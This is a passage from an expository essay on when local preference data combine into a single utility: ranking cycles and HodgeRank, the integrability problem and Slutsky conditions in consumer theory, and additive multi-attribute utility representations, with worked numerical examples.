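The network has a hole if some loop of comparisons surrounds a region that isn't completely filled by triangles of mutually compared options. The ring of four has a hole, but comparing A with C would fill it with two triangles. A loop of three options has no hole because it is itself such a triangle.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if every triangle sums to zero and the network has no holes, then some set of scores reproduces all the margins. This is because the sums of the triangles covering a loop add up to the sum around the loop. Each line inside the loop belongs to two triangles, which cross it in opposite directions, so its margin cancels and only the margins on the loop itself remain. If all the triangle sums are zero, the loop's sum is zero too.

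Lim explains that a network has as many independent harmonic patterns as independent holes, so a network without holes has none. The ring has one hole, so every harmonic record on it is a multiple of the pattern above. Consistent triangles elsewhere in the network don't rule out an inconsistent loop if a hole remains. Jiang and colleagues give a six-option example in which every triangle is consistent but a loop through all six options is not.

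Complete data have no holes, because lines from one option on a loop to all the others cut the loop into triangles. Comparing one reference option with every other option also leaves no holes, because each line of a loop then forms a triangle with the reference option. Ten options have 45 pairs, but nine comparisons with the reference option are enough to close every hole.

Pooled data may compare nearly every pair of items even when each person rates very few. In the Netflix data, about 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but only 0.22% of film pairs had no comparison, because a pair counts as compared once a single viewer has rated both films. One person's answers are likely to leave far more pairs uncompared.

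This theorem requires margins, and Jiang and colleagues note that it has no counterpart for bare orderings. Suppose we add an option R to the ring of four, and the agent prefers R to all the others. The new triangles are R with A and B, R with B and C, and so on. Each can be ranked with R at the top, and together they close the hole, yet A, B, C and D still form a cycle. With margins of 1 around the ring, the triangles could not all be consistent. If R beats A by r, then consistency requires R to beat B by r + 1, C by r + 2, D by r + 3, and finally A by r + 4, which contradicts the original margin of r.

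Orderings therefore need a stronger condition. Every loop of four or more options must have a shortcut, meaning a comparison between two options that are not neighbours on the loop. Lim calls such networks chordal. A shortcut splits a cycle into two shorter loops, and at least one of these is also a cycle, whichever way the agent ranks the pair. Repeating this eventually leaves a cycle of three options, which a triangle check detects. Complete data also meet this condition, so checking their triangles is enough with or without margins.

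The split between the curl and harmonic parts also depends on which loops the analyst fills in. Hirani and colleagues note that one could fill in longer loops as well as triangles. If we filled in loops of four, the ring's pattern would count as curl. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) adds that the split can vary with the sample of pairs and the weighting. The best-fitting scores also depend on the pairs and weights, but not on which loops we fill in.

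Some statistical models have no harmonic part by construction. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) extends this model to allow cycles and assigns a margin to every pair, including pairs nobody compared. For the ring, such a model would have to supply margins for A against C and B against D, and the inconsistency would appear as failing triangles. We can't tell from such a model whether the original record had holes.

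### Gluing rankings and utilities together

We can also treat each comparison in the ring as a domain and try to match the local utility functions, as we did for the three-option cycle. Because the margins are fixed, we can only add a constant to each function. If A starts at 1, matching at B, C and D in turn gives B = 0, C = −1, D = −2 and finally A = −3. The two values for A differ by 4, which is the sum of the margins around the loop.

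Sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how local data fit together, has a general way to measure this problem. *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* (2025) explains that, given the differences that should hold on the overlaps, the first cohomology group measures the obstruction to finding local data that produce them. In the network of comparisons, this group corresponds exactly to the harmonic patterns. The gluing view therefore explains why the ring and the Penrose triangle look so alike. The theory requires data that can be added and subtracted, so it applies to margins but not to rankings.

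Sargsyan uses sheaves for rankings anyway, but without cohomology. The dots in this network are sources, such as reviewers, and a line joins two sources that have ranked some of the same options. The line marks a conflict if the two sources order their shared options differently. One example has three sources:

- Source 1 ranks A over B over C.
- Source 2 ranks B over C over D.
- Source 3 ranks C over D over A.

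Sources 1 and 2 agree about B and C, and sources 2 and 3 agree about C and D, but sources 1 and 3 disagree about A and C. Removing source 1 or source 3 leaves a common ranking, but removing source 2 does not. HodgeRank can't show this because it pools the sources into one margin per pair. Sargsyan's check also doesn't require strengths of preference, so its result doesn't depend on how someone converts rankings into numbers.

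However, the check finds no conflict in the ring if each comparison comes from a different source, because any two sources then share at most one option, and they need two to disagree. Sargsyan's remedy is to merge sources by finding all the rankings that agree with every source in the group. Merging the first three sources in the ring leaves only the ranking A, B, C, D. The merged source now shares both A and D with the fourth source, which ranks them in the opposite order, so merging all four leaves no ranking. Sargsyan proves that the outcome depends only on which sources we merge, not on the order in which we merge them. Merging every source is equivalent to searching the whole record for a cycle, so it detects nothing new, but smaller merges show which groups of sources can still agree.

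In Prasad's theory, where utilities vary continuously with the agent's state of information, local expected-utility functions may fail to match because their zeros and units differ. The stronger comparability condition guarantees a global function by requiring one pair of lotteries such that, in each neighbourhood of states, the agent either strictly prefers the second to the first or is indifferent among all lotteries. Setting the first lottery's utility to 0 and the second's to 1 then fixes the zero and the unit wherever the agent has a strict preference. The pair plays a similar role to the reference option R in the network, but it also has to fix the unit.

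Prasad gives an example without such a pair. The state is a number x between 0 and 2, and there are two prizes. The agent prefers the second prize when x is below 1 and the first when x is above 1. If we always give the better prize a utility of 1 and the worse prize 0, the second prize's utility drops from 1 to 0 at x = 1, so the utility functions on either side do not join continuously. Giving the first prize a utility of x and the second a utility of 1 does produce a continuous utility function. But another continuous function also represents these preferences, and the factor that converts one into the other grows without limit near x = 1, so the usual uniqueness of expected utility fails.

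In a second example, the agent prefers one prize if a mathematical conjecture turns out true and the other if it turns out false. Utility functions exist for both outcomes, but none extends continuously to the stage when the conjecture is still open. Neither example contains a cycle. The problem is that in some states the agent cannot compare the two prizes, and the network of margins cannot represent such states.

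### Which comparison is wrong?

A large harmonic part shows that no scores fit the margins well, but it doesn't show which comparison is wrong. Suppose the agent's true scores are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. A should beat D by 3, but someone mistakenly records that D beats A by 1. This produces the ring above. The single error has size 4, but the harmonic part spreads it evenly, with 1 on each line.

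An error of 4 in any of the other three comparisons could have produced the same record. Correcting the comparison of D with A gives the ranking A, B, C, D, while correcting the comparison of A with B instead gives B, C, D, A. Each of the four possible corrections puts a different option first, and nothing in the record favours one correction over another.

Jiang and colleagues note that a harmonic part is usually nonzero on almost every line. To find a small set of suspect comparisons, they propose adding circulations around triangles until the inconsistency falls on as few lines as possible. This can't help with the ring, which has no triangles, but asking two more questions can. If A beats C by 2, the triangle A, B, C is consistent and the triangle A, C, D fails. If B beats D by 2, the triangle B, C, D is consistent and the triangle A, B, D fails. The only comparison in both failing triangles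 is D against A, so if we know that exactly one comparison is wrong, it must be that one.

But Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles need not come from errors and can arise when one person judges options by several criteria. The ring might then accurately record what the person prefers in each pair. Repairing it with HodgeRank would replace four strict preferences with indifference among all four options.

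## When do local trade-offs add up to a utility function?

Consumer theory deals with bundles whose quantities vary continuously, so it uses the trade-off rates at each bundle, also called exchange rates, instead of margins between separate options. Even if the rates at each bundle agree with one another, as the currency rates did, the rates at different bundles may not come from a single utility function. Economists call this the integrability problem, because recovering a function from its slopes requires integration.

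### A loop of indifferent trades

The problem doesn't arise with two goods. At each bundle, the exchange rate gives the direction in which the person can trade and remain indifferent. Following that direction from bundle to bundle traces an indifference curve, and if the rates vary smoothly enough, the curves never cross. We can number the curves from worse to better, and the numbers are a utility function. A person who makes only indifferent trades stays on one curve and can return to an earlier bundle only by going back along it.

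With three goods, the person can return by a different route. Suppose that one unit of x is worth 2 − y units of z, where y is the amount of y the person holds (always less than 2), and that one unit of y is always worth 1 unit of z. The person starts with some z but no x or y, and accepts only trades that leave them indifferent:

| Trade | Holdings of x and y before the trade | Rate in z | Change in z |
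|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one y | 0 and 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Buy one x | 0 and 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 |
| Sell one y | 1 and 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Sell one x | 1 and 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | +2 |

The person ends with no x, no y and one more unit of z than at the start. In the reverse order, they buy x for 2 units of z and y for 1, then sell each for 1, and end with one unit less. No utility function can describe this person, because it would have to stay constant through all four trades yet give the final bundle a different value from the first, which has a different amount of z.

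These preferences are coherent whenever one good stays fixed. If y is fixed, (2 − y)x + z is a utility function for the other two goods. If x is fixed, y + z works, and if z is fixed, x − ln(2 − y) works. The conflict appears only when all three quantities can change. Small trades can also produce it. A loop with trades of 0.1 units still gains 0.01 units of z, so there is no utility function even in a tiny neighbourhood of a bundle.

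We can also turn the reverse loop into a cycle of strict preferences. If the person gets an extra 0.25 units of z in each trade, they give 1.75 units for x and 0.75 for y, then receive 1.25 for each. They strictly prefer each trade to not trading, yet they end where they began. The mathematician Jean Ville proposed in 1946 that a rational consumer's exchange rates should never allow such a cycle. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, proves that this requirement, Ville's axiom, holds exactly when some utility function has the given exchange rates.

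### The Frobenius condition

There is a way to test for such loops without trying them all. Let a be the worth of a unit of x in terms of z, and b the worth of a unit of y. Both may depend on all three quantities. The Frobenius condition is

∂a/∂y − b · ∂a/∂z = ∂b/∂x − a · ∂b/∂z.

The left side is the rate at which the worth of x changes as the person trades z for y at their own exchange rate. The right side is the rate at which the worth of y changes as they trade z for x in the same way. So the condition requires each good to affect the other's worth equally. In the example, the left side is −1, because each extra unit of y lowers the worth of x by one unit of z. The right side is 0, because x doesn't affect the worth of y.

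If we change the second rate so that a unit of y is worth 2 − x units of z, both sides equal −1, and 2x + 2y − xy + z is a utility function. Over the four trades, the person now gives up 2 and 1 units of z and gets back 1 and 2, so they end with exactly what they had.

For any number of goods, we can write gᵢ for the subjective value of good i at a given bundle, so that gᵢ/gⱼ is the exchange rate between goods i and j. Only these ratios matter, so a utility function's slopes have to be proportional to the values but need not equal them. The condition is then that

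gᵢ(∂gⱼ/∂xₖ − ∂gₖ/∂xⱼ) + gⱼ(∂gₖ/∂xᵢ − ∂gᵢ/∂xₖ) + gₖ(∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ) = 0

for every three goods i, j and k. With only two goods, at least two of the three labels must refer to the same good, and the terms cancel. With three or more, the condition is demanding. Hosoya shows that the exchange rates satisfying it form a "nowhere dense" set, so arbitrarily small changes to the rates can break it. This is a fact about all possible rates, and real people's rates could still satisfy the condition if something about how people value goods makes them do so.

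Giovanni Battista Antonelli referred to the condition in 1886, in the first monograph on the problem. The mathematician Vito Volterra criticized Vilfredo Pareto's treatment in 1906, and Pareto then tried to do without the condition, arguing that it concerned the order in which people consume goods. Order matters in the loop above, because acquiring one x and one y takes 2 units of z if y comes first and 3 if x does. *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian Theorem* credits Eugen Slutsky with proving in 1915 that demand functions derived from a utility function must satisfy the condition. In 1950 Samuelson described a consumer who violates it as "easily cheated", because three trades, each of which left the consumer indifferent, could together leave them with less of everything.

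### From demand to utility

Economists rarely observe exchange rates directly. They are more likely to estimate a demand function, which specifies the amount qᵢ(p, m) of each good i that a consumer buys at prices p and income m. The corresponding test uses the Slutsky matrix, whose entries are

sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ · ∂qᵢ/∂m.

The first term is the effect of good j's price on purchases of good i. A price rise also makes the consumer poorer, so the second term adds the effect of just enough extra income to afford their old bundle. The entry sᵢⱼ is therefore a compensated price effect.

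Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1971 when such a demand function has a utility function behind it. Border (2003), in *The “Integrability Problem”*, gives five conditions:

- The consumer always spends their whole income.
- Purchases are differentiable functions of prices and income.
- The Slutsky matrix is symmetric, so sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ for every pair of goods.
- The Slutsky matrix is negative semidefinite, meaning that the sum of sᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j is never positive, whatever numbers v we choose.
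- As income changes, purchases change at a bounded rate. One bound must cover all incomes within any given range of prices, provided that the range stays away from zero and infinity.

If all five conditions hold, some utility function makes every purchase the unique best choice among the affordable bundles that the consumer would buy in some situation. Symmetry and negative semidefiniteness are also necessary. *On Integrability and Changing Tastes* (Kannai, Selden and Wei, 2015) states a version for twice continuously differentiable demand, in which a well-behaved utility function exists if and only if these two conditions hold.

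Border also explains how to recover the function:

1. Start from some prices and income. Work out how income would have to change with prices to keep the consumer equally well off. If e(p) is the required income, its slope in each price must equal the amount bought, so ∂e/∂pᵢ = qᵢ(p, e).
2. Choose reference prices. Use e to convert every combination of prices and income into the income at reference prices that would be just as good.
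3. For each bundle, find prices and an income at which the consumer would buy it.
4. Use the equivalent income from step 2 as the bundle's utility.

Suppose someone with income m always spends half of it on apples, at a price p, and half on milk, at a price of 1. They buy m/(2p) apples, so step 1 requires e′ = e/(2p), and e must therefore grow in proportion to √p. With a reference price of 1 for apples, an income of m at price p is as good as an income of m/√p at the reference price. The person buys x apples and y litres of milk when p = y/x and m = 2y. Substituting these into m/√p gives a utility of 2√(xy). Four apples and one litre of milk have a utility of 4, the same as the two apples and two litres that the person would buy with an income of 4 at the reference prices.

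Many rankings may fit the finite list of purchases in Afriat's theorem, but essentially only one ranking of the bundles the consumer buys fits a complete demand function that meets Hurwicz and Uzawa's conditions.

### What each Slutsky condition excludes

Without symmetry, the first step of the recovery can give contradictory answers. Suppose someone buys 10 − 2p + r apples and 10 − 2r loaves, where p and r are the prices of an apple and a loaf, and spends the rest of their income on a third good. Raising the price of a loaf by 1 increases apple purchases by 1, but the price of an apple doesn't affect how many loaves they buy.

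The extra income needed to compensate this person when both prices rise from 1 to 2 depends on which price rises first. If apples go up first, step 1 gives 8 for the apples and then 7 for the bread, or 15 in total. If bread goes up first, it gives 7 for the bread and then 9 for the apples, or 16 in total. A utility maximizer needs the same compensation either way, because the final prices are the same. If the person instead bought 10 − 2r + p loaves, the matrix would be symmetric and both orders would give 17.

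Negative semidefiniteness means that a compensated rise in a good's price can't lead the consumer to buy more of it. Hosoya gives the example of a consumer who values each of two goods in proportion to the amount they already have, as they would with the utility function (x² + y²)/2. At prices of 1 and an income of 2, the consumer's exchange rate equals the price ratio at the bundle (1, 1), so they stop trading there. But (1, 1) is the worst bundle on the budget line, with a utility of 1 compared with 2 for (2, 0). The Slutsky matrix of these stopping points is symmetric, but its own-price entries are +1/2, so negative semidefiniteness rules this case out. A consumer who started slightly away from (1, 1) and kept making improving trades would move further away from it.

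The two conditions also rule out different kinds of conflict between purchases. For differentiable demand, negative semidefiniteness is equivalent to a slightly weakened form of the weak axiom, while symmetry excludes the longer cycles that the weak axiom allows. Gale's three-good consumer has such a cycle and therefore, as Hosoya points out, must violate Ville's axiom.

### Local and global integrability

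The Frobenius theorem is local. Border states it for continuously differentiable demand, where symmetry guarantees a solution to step 1 near every combination of prices and income, but that solution might not extend to prices far away. Hurwicz and Uzawa added the bound on income effects to ensure that it does. *Non-smooth integrability theory* (Hosoya, 2024) reports that Hosoya's 2017 work removed the need for this bound by using negative semidefiniteness to extend the solution.

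Local utility functions can also fail to combine when the set of bundles has a hole, like the one in the ring of four options. Suppose we know a person's exchange rates except at bundles where (x, y) is within one unit of (5, 5). Elsewhere, a unit of x is worth 2 − (y − 5)/d² units of z and a unit of y is worth 2 + (x − 5)/d², where d is the distance of (x, y) from (5, 5). These rates are positive and satisfy the Frobenius condition, so every bundle has a neighbourhood with a utility function. But a person who makes indifferent trades in a full anticlockwise circle around the hole ends with the same x and y and 2π (about 6.28) fewer units of z, so no single utility function fits all the known rates. Any smooth rates that filled the hole would violate the condition somewhere inside it.

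Data sets often omit whole goods. Epstein (1982), in *Integrability of Incomplete Systems of Demand Functions*, studied the case where we know the demand functions for only some of the goods a person buys. The conditions for a local utility function resemble those for complete data, but he found that the global analysis "differs markedly". Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, explain that knowing only the ratio of a function's slopes in two variables identifies the function only up to its dependence on the others. For example, we can use the rate at which a person would trade apples for loaves to work out how they rank bundles with the same amount of cheese, but not whether they would give up some cheese for an extra apple.

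Real demand also has kinks, often at the point where someone begins to buy a good. In an example from Hosoya's paper on non-smooth demand, a consumer chooses between two goods that each have a price of 1. They buy only the first good until their income reaches 0.25, then spend any additional income on the second. The demand function has no derivative at that point, so the original theorem doesn't apply. Hosoya proves that a utility function can still be recovered if purchases change at a bounded rate within any bounded range of strictly positive prices and incomes, and the Slutsky conditions hold almost everywhere. In the example, the recovered utility function ranks bundles by √x₁ + x₂.

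Some restriction on the kinks is necessary because, as Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1977, a demand function that is merely continuous can fit two continuous utility functions that rank bundles differently. Hosoya's condition excludes such cases if the consumer would buy a wide enough range of bundles. He also proves that, under further conditions, if an estimated demand function approaches the true one as data accumulate, the utility function calculated from it approaches the true utility function. This matters to statisticians because their estimates of purchases may improve even if their estimates of slopes don't.

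### Couples and people who live alone

Household data often fail these tests of demand theory, especially the test of symmetry, as Lechene and Preston (2000) note in *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models*. They cite a 1998 study in which Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori tested symmetry on Canadian data and rejected it for couples but not for people living alone.

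A couple's purchases may not fit a single utility function, even if both partners have consistent preferences. In Browning and colleagues' model, a couple chooses purchases to maximize μuₐ + u_b, where uₐ and u_b are the partners' utility functions and μ is the weight on the first partner's. If μ never changed, this sum would be the household's utility function. But μ may depend on prices and incomes, perhaps because they affect each partner's bargaining power. The household's preferences would then change when prices do.

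Suppose Ann and Ben share an income of 100 equally and all prices are 1. Ann spends half her share on apples and half on cheese, while Ben spends half of his on loaves and half on cheese. They buy 25 apples, 25 loaves and 50 units of cheese. Then the price of an apple rises by 0.01, and the couple receives an extra 0.25 so that they can still afford their old purchases. If their shares stay equal, they buy 0.0625 more loaves. If the price of a loaf had risen by 0.01 instead, with the same compensation, they would have bought 0.0625 more apples, as symmetry requires.

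But suppose they agree that Ann should get 50.1% of the income when the price of apples rises, and that the shares should stay equal when the price of bread rises. They now buy only about 0.012 more loaves when apples become more expensive, but still buy 0.0625 more apples when bread does. The couple's Slutsky matrix is no longer symmetric, even though Ann and Ben each maximize a fixed utility function.

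The model also predicts the form of the asymmetry. Prices' additional effect on the couple's purchases comes only through the single number μ. The additional effect of price j on good i is therefore how much purchases of good i respond to μ, multiplied by how much μ responds to a compensated change in price j. A matrix of such products has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. A household is efficient if no other affordable purchases would make one member better off without making another worse off. Browning and Chiappori proved that the Slutsky matrix of an efficient household with k members is the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank k − 1. In the Canadian data, they couldn't reject the rank-one prediction for couples.

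This result is consistent with couples being efficient but doesn't establish it. Lechene and Preston consider partners who each spend their own income on private and shared goods, taking the other's purchases as given. If both contribute to every shared good and have the same separable preferences among those goods, the departure from symmetry has rank at most two. It has rank at most one if the partners have identical preferences overall, and it vanishes if each partner's preferences imply fixed budget shares. If only one partner pays for some of the shared goods, the rank is generally higher. A rank-one departure therefore counts against many, but not all, kinds of uncooperative couple.

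One person can also fail the test if their tastes change. Kannai and colleagues consider someone who plans spending for several periods and later ranks the remaining options differently. Such a person's demand doesn't satisfy the Slutsky conditions in general, but it does in some cases, so a person who passes may not have had one stable utility function.

### How far to trust a rejection

Most tests assume a formula for demand, and if the formula is wrong, the test can find asymmetry where there is none. Gunsilius and Sithole (2025) criticize earlier parametric tests for this in *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry*. Averaging across people creates another problem. Kono (2025) notes in *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* that average demand can violate the conditions even when every individual satisfies them, and can satisfy them when individuals don't.

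Avoiding a formula doesn't solve the problem if researchers observe each person only once. The Slutsky matrix depends on how a person's purchases change with income, multiplied by the amounts that the same person buys. To average this product, researchers need to know what the same people would buy at two different incomes. Kono proves that, under smoothness conditions, for any set of one-off observations there is a population with a symmetric average Slutsky matrix that could have produced it. Researchers could measure the average matrix if they observed each person twice. Limits on how strongly purchases respond to income would also make a test possible.

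Gunsilius and Sithole found a way to test one-off observations without using the average matrix. They use the whole distribution of purchases, including how purchases of one good vary among people who buy the same amount of another, to derive an equation that must hold if every individual's matrix is symmetric. The test assumes that, after accounting for observed characteristics and for the unobserved factors that influence income, people's remaining differences in taste are unrelated to prices and income. If that assumption holds, a failure shows that not every individual's matrix is symmetric. A pass is inconclusive because the equation can hold even when some matrices are not symmetric.

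A wrong formula is less of a problem for Browning and Chiappori's comparison, because it might well have led them to reject symmetry for single people too. But failing to reject symmetry is weaker evidence than rejecting it. If the test had less statistical power for single people, it could have produced the same contrast even if their demand was also asymmetric.

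## When do scales fitted to separate attributes or regions combine into one?

The Frobenius and Slutsky conditions guarantee that a utility function exists, but it may mix the goods in complicated ways. Advisers and survey designers usually want a simpler function that they can measure piece by piece. For a job, they might fit one scale to pay and another to holiday, then add the two scores. An additive representation has this form:

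U(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the level of attribute i and vᵢ is the scale for that attribute.

### Separable attributes

A group of attributes is separable if the agent's ranking of options that differ only in those attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Suppose someone prefers £40,000 and two weeks' holiday to £30,000 and four weeks when both jobs have a short commute. If pay and holiday form a separable group, they must have the same preference when both commutes are long. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) calls preferences separable if every group of attributes has this property. Additive preferences are always separable, because the commute adds the same score to both jobs and so doesn't affect which one ranks higher.

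In 1960 Debreu proved the converse, that an additive representation exists if all the attributes vary continuously, at least three of them matter to the agent, and the agent's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and separable. Root and Sadler's *A Theory of Network Games Part I* (2026) restates a later version that needs less checking. For separability, it requires only that when two options share the level of one attribute, changing that level in both never changes how the agent ranks them. The scales are unique up to a common unit and separate zeros, so any other set that works replaces each scale vᵢ with λvᵢ + cᵢ, with the same positive λ for every attribute.

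Some attributes, such as whether a flat has a lift, can't vary continuously. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* derives the classical theorems when only two or three attributes can be adjusted finely enough to produce exact ties. The number depends on which conditions the preferences satisfy.

With two attributes, separability says very little. Anyone who always wants more pay and more holiday satisfies it, but many such people have no additive representation. Let p and h count steps of pay and holiday above some basic job, and suppose that

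U = p + h + ph(h − 1)/4

for values between 0 and 2. More of either is always better. The jobs (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie with a utility of 1, and (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) tie with a utility of 2. On additive scales, these ties would make both pay steps and both holiday steps the same size, so (2, 1) and (1, 2) would also have to tie. But their utilities are 3 and 3.5.

Two attributes must also meet the hexagon condition, which requires the last tie to hold whenever the earlier ones do, whatever the levels of the two attributes. Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a reprint of the 1960 paper, credits the geometry to G. Thomsen, who studied three families of parallel straight lines. Here the families are the lines of equal pay, the lines of equal holiday and the indifference curves. Preferences are additive if we can stretch the two axes so that all the indifference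 curves become parallel straight lines.

A third attribute makes this condition unnecessary because it can serve as a yardstick. Suppose that some shorter commute is worth exactly as much as the first pay step. It must also be worth as much as the first holiday step, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie. Separability then lets us make either swap at any level of the remaining attribute:

1. Start from (1, 1) with the long commute. Swapping the holiday step for the short commute gives a tie with (1, 0) and the short commute. But (1, 1) also ties with (2, 0), so the short commute is worth as much as the second pay step.
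2. Swapping the pay step instead gives a tie with (0, 1) and the short commute. Since (1, 1) also ties with (0, 2), the short commute is worth as much as the second holiday step.
3. Therefore (2, 1) and (1, 2), both with the long commute, each tie with (1, 1) and the short commute. They must tie with each other.

### What overlapping groups add

Suppose a person judges a trip to Rome and Lisbon by the days spent in each city and the quality of each hotel, with a utility of

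(Rome days × Rome quality) + (Lisbon days × Lisbon quality).

The two Rome attributes form a separable group, and so do the two Lisbon attributes. The two numbers of days don't, because how they rank depends on hotel quality. If both hotels have a quality of 1, two days in Rome and one in Lisbon tie with one in Rome and two in Lisbon. Raising the Rome hotel's quality to 2 makes the longer stay in Rome better, by 5 to 4. Two separable groups that don't overlap therefore give one score per city, but not a separate scale for each attribute.

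W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that when two separable groups of attributes overlap, other groups must be separable too. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) restates his theorem. If two separable groups share an attribute and neither contains the other, then five further groups are separable: all the attributes in either group, those in both, those in the first only, those in the second only, and those in exactly one of the two.

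Suppose Rome quality and Lisbon days also form a separable group. This group overlaps both of the others, so applying Gorman's theorem repeatedly shows that every group of the four attributes is separable. By Debreu's theorem, the utility is then a sum of four scales. Three checks are therefore enough to cover all 14 groups of the four attributes (leaving out the empty group and the full set). The traveller above must fail the third check. When the other two attributes equal 1, the traveller is indifferent between a Rome quality of 2 with one Lisbon day and a Rome quality of 1 with two Lisbon days, but prefers the first combination if the stay in Rome lasts two days.

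This saves an interviewer a lot of work, but anyone who assumes a few overlapping groups for convenience has also assumed an additive utility function. The theorem also requires strict separability. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which it fails under a weaker, nonstrict form of separability.

### Setting the weights

As with the fruit and dairy gambles, measuring each attribute separately leaves their relative weight open. Suppose an adviser has used gambles over pay alone, and then over holiday alone, to fit these scales:

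| Pay | Score u | Holiday | Score v |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0 | 2 weeks | 0 |
| £30,000 | 0.6 | 4 weeks | 0.7 |
| £40,000 | 1 | 6 weeks | 1 |

The total score is wu + v for some positive weight w. Changing the zero of either scale adds the same constant to every job's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A job with £40,000 and two weeks scores w, while one with £30,000 and six weeks scores 0.6w + 1. The first is better if w is above 2.5, and the second if w is below 2.5.

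One trade-off between the attributes is enough to determine w. If the person is indifferent between £40,000 with two weeks and £30,000 with four weeks, then w = 0.6w + 0.7, so w = 1.75. The six-week job then scores higher, at 2.05 compared with 1.75. With n attributes, the adviser needs n − 1 such trade-offs, as long as they connect all the scales.

The weight depends on the range of each scale. If the adviser had studied holidays of only two to four weeks and given four weeks a score of 1, the same tie would have made w equal to 2.5, even though the person's preferences hadn't changed. So asking people how important pay is compared with holiday can't give a usable weight unless they are told how much pay and how much holiday.

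### Additive and multiplicative forms

The calculation above assumed that the scores from gambles add up. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's work on decisions with several attributes starts from a weaker assumption, utility independence. An attribute is utility independent if the agent's ranking of gambles over it doesn't depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed. Utility independence implies separability, because a certain outcome is a special case of a gamble, but separability doesn't imply utility independence.

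Suppose pay and holiday are each utility independent of the other. A longer holiday can then change only the zero and the unit of the pay scale, since any other change would alter the ranking of some gambles over pay. The same is true of the holiday scale when pay changes. If the worst job has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, the utility function must be

U = k₁u + k₂v + (1 − k₁ − k₂)uv,

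where k₁ is the utility of the best pay with the worst holiday, and k₂ is the utility of the worst pay with the best holiday. If k₁ + k₂ = 1, the last term disappears and the form is additive.

We can test which form applies by offering a person a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives either the best job or the worst job. The second gives either the best pay with the worst holiday or the worst pay with the best holiday. Their expected utilities are 1/2 and (k₁ + k₂)/2. If the additive form holds, k₁ + k₂ = 1 and the person is indifferent. If the sum is below 1, as with k₁ = 0.5 and k₂ = 0.3, the person prefers the first toss, and each attribute is worth more when the other is good. If the sum is above 1, the person prefers the second toss, and a good level of one attribute partly makes up for a bad level of the other.

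For more attributes, the general form is

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

The multiplicative formula applies if every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest and the kᵢ don't add up to 1. If the kᵢ add up to 1, U is the weighted sum of the scores. Keeney proves that Gorman's theorem also holds for utility independence, so showing that a few overlapping groups are utility independent is again enough to establish that all the others are.

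Choices without risk can't show whether a person's utility is additive or multiplicative. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a person with multiplicative utility also ranks riskless options additively, but on different scales. An adviser who has checked only Debreu's conditions therefore doesn't know whether the scores from gambles can be added.

### Additive everywhere, but not as a whole

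So far, the agent could face every combination of levels, but real options often leave some out. *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets I* (Wakker, 1991) gives an example with only four options, listed here from most to least preferred: (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, −1, 1), (0, 0, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The agent prefers (0, 0) to (−1, 1) in the last two places when the first two are 1 and 1, but reverses that preference when they are 0 and 0. Checking one shared attribute at a time does not detect this reversal, because the options that would connect the two comparisons are missing.

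When a connected region with continuous attributes includes every combination of levels, additive scales fitted to small parts of it can be combined into scales for the whole region, but for other regions this can fail. A short argument for combining the scales runs as follows. We cover the region with small boxes, each containing every combination of levels within some ranges, and fit additive scales to each box. We then match the zeros and units where two boxes overlap, until the scales cover the whole region. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II*, found this argument or small variations of it in several published papers and showed that it is wrong. Even where the conclusion is true, it needs a longer proof. Root and Sadler still use the short argument to sketch an extension of their own theorem, without discussing the missing steps.

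Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993) give a two-attribute counterexample in *From local to global additive representation*. In a simple version, each job has pay x₁ and holiday x₂, both measured on scales from −2 to 2, where 0 is typical. No employer offers a job that is typical or better on both, so the possible jobs form a square with one quarter missing. A person ranks these jobs by the total x₁ + x₂, but counts only half the total when it is positive and pay is above typical.

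One researcher surveys a person's preferences among all jobs with below-typical pay, and another surveys the same person's preferences among all jobs with below-typical holiday. If x₁ and x₂ are a job's pay and holiday relative to typical, the person values jobs in the first survey at x₁ + x₂, and those in the second at the same total, but halved when it is positive. Both researchers find that x₁ + x₂ fits perfectly, because halving the positive totals doesn't change their order. The surveys also give the same values for every job they share. But the person strictly prefers the job (−1.4, 1.6) to the job (1.6, −1.4), because although both total 0.2, the second counts for only 0.1.

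No other additive scales would help. The first survey includes every holiday level and determines the holiday scale up to its zero and unit, and the second does the same for pay. The shared jobs then fix a common unit, which leaves x₁ + x₂ as the only candidate. The scales fail to combine even though the person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, additive scales fit around every job, and the region has no hole like the one in the ring of comparisons.

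### Chateauneuf and Wakker's theorem

Chateauneuf and Wakker proved that local additive scales do combine under three further conditions. Their theorem covers a region without its boundary, and preferences that are complete, transitive, continuous and increasing in every attribute. If each option has a neighbourhood with an additive representation, the whole region has one, provided that:

1. The region is connected, meaning that it is in one piece.
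2. For every level of every attribute, the options with exactly that level are connected.
3. For every option, the options that the agent ranks equal to it are connected.

The global representation is continuous and unique up to a common unit and separate zeros. The proof repairs the box-by-box argument:

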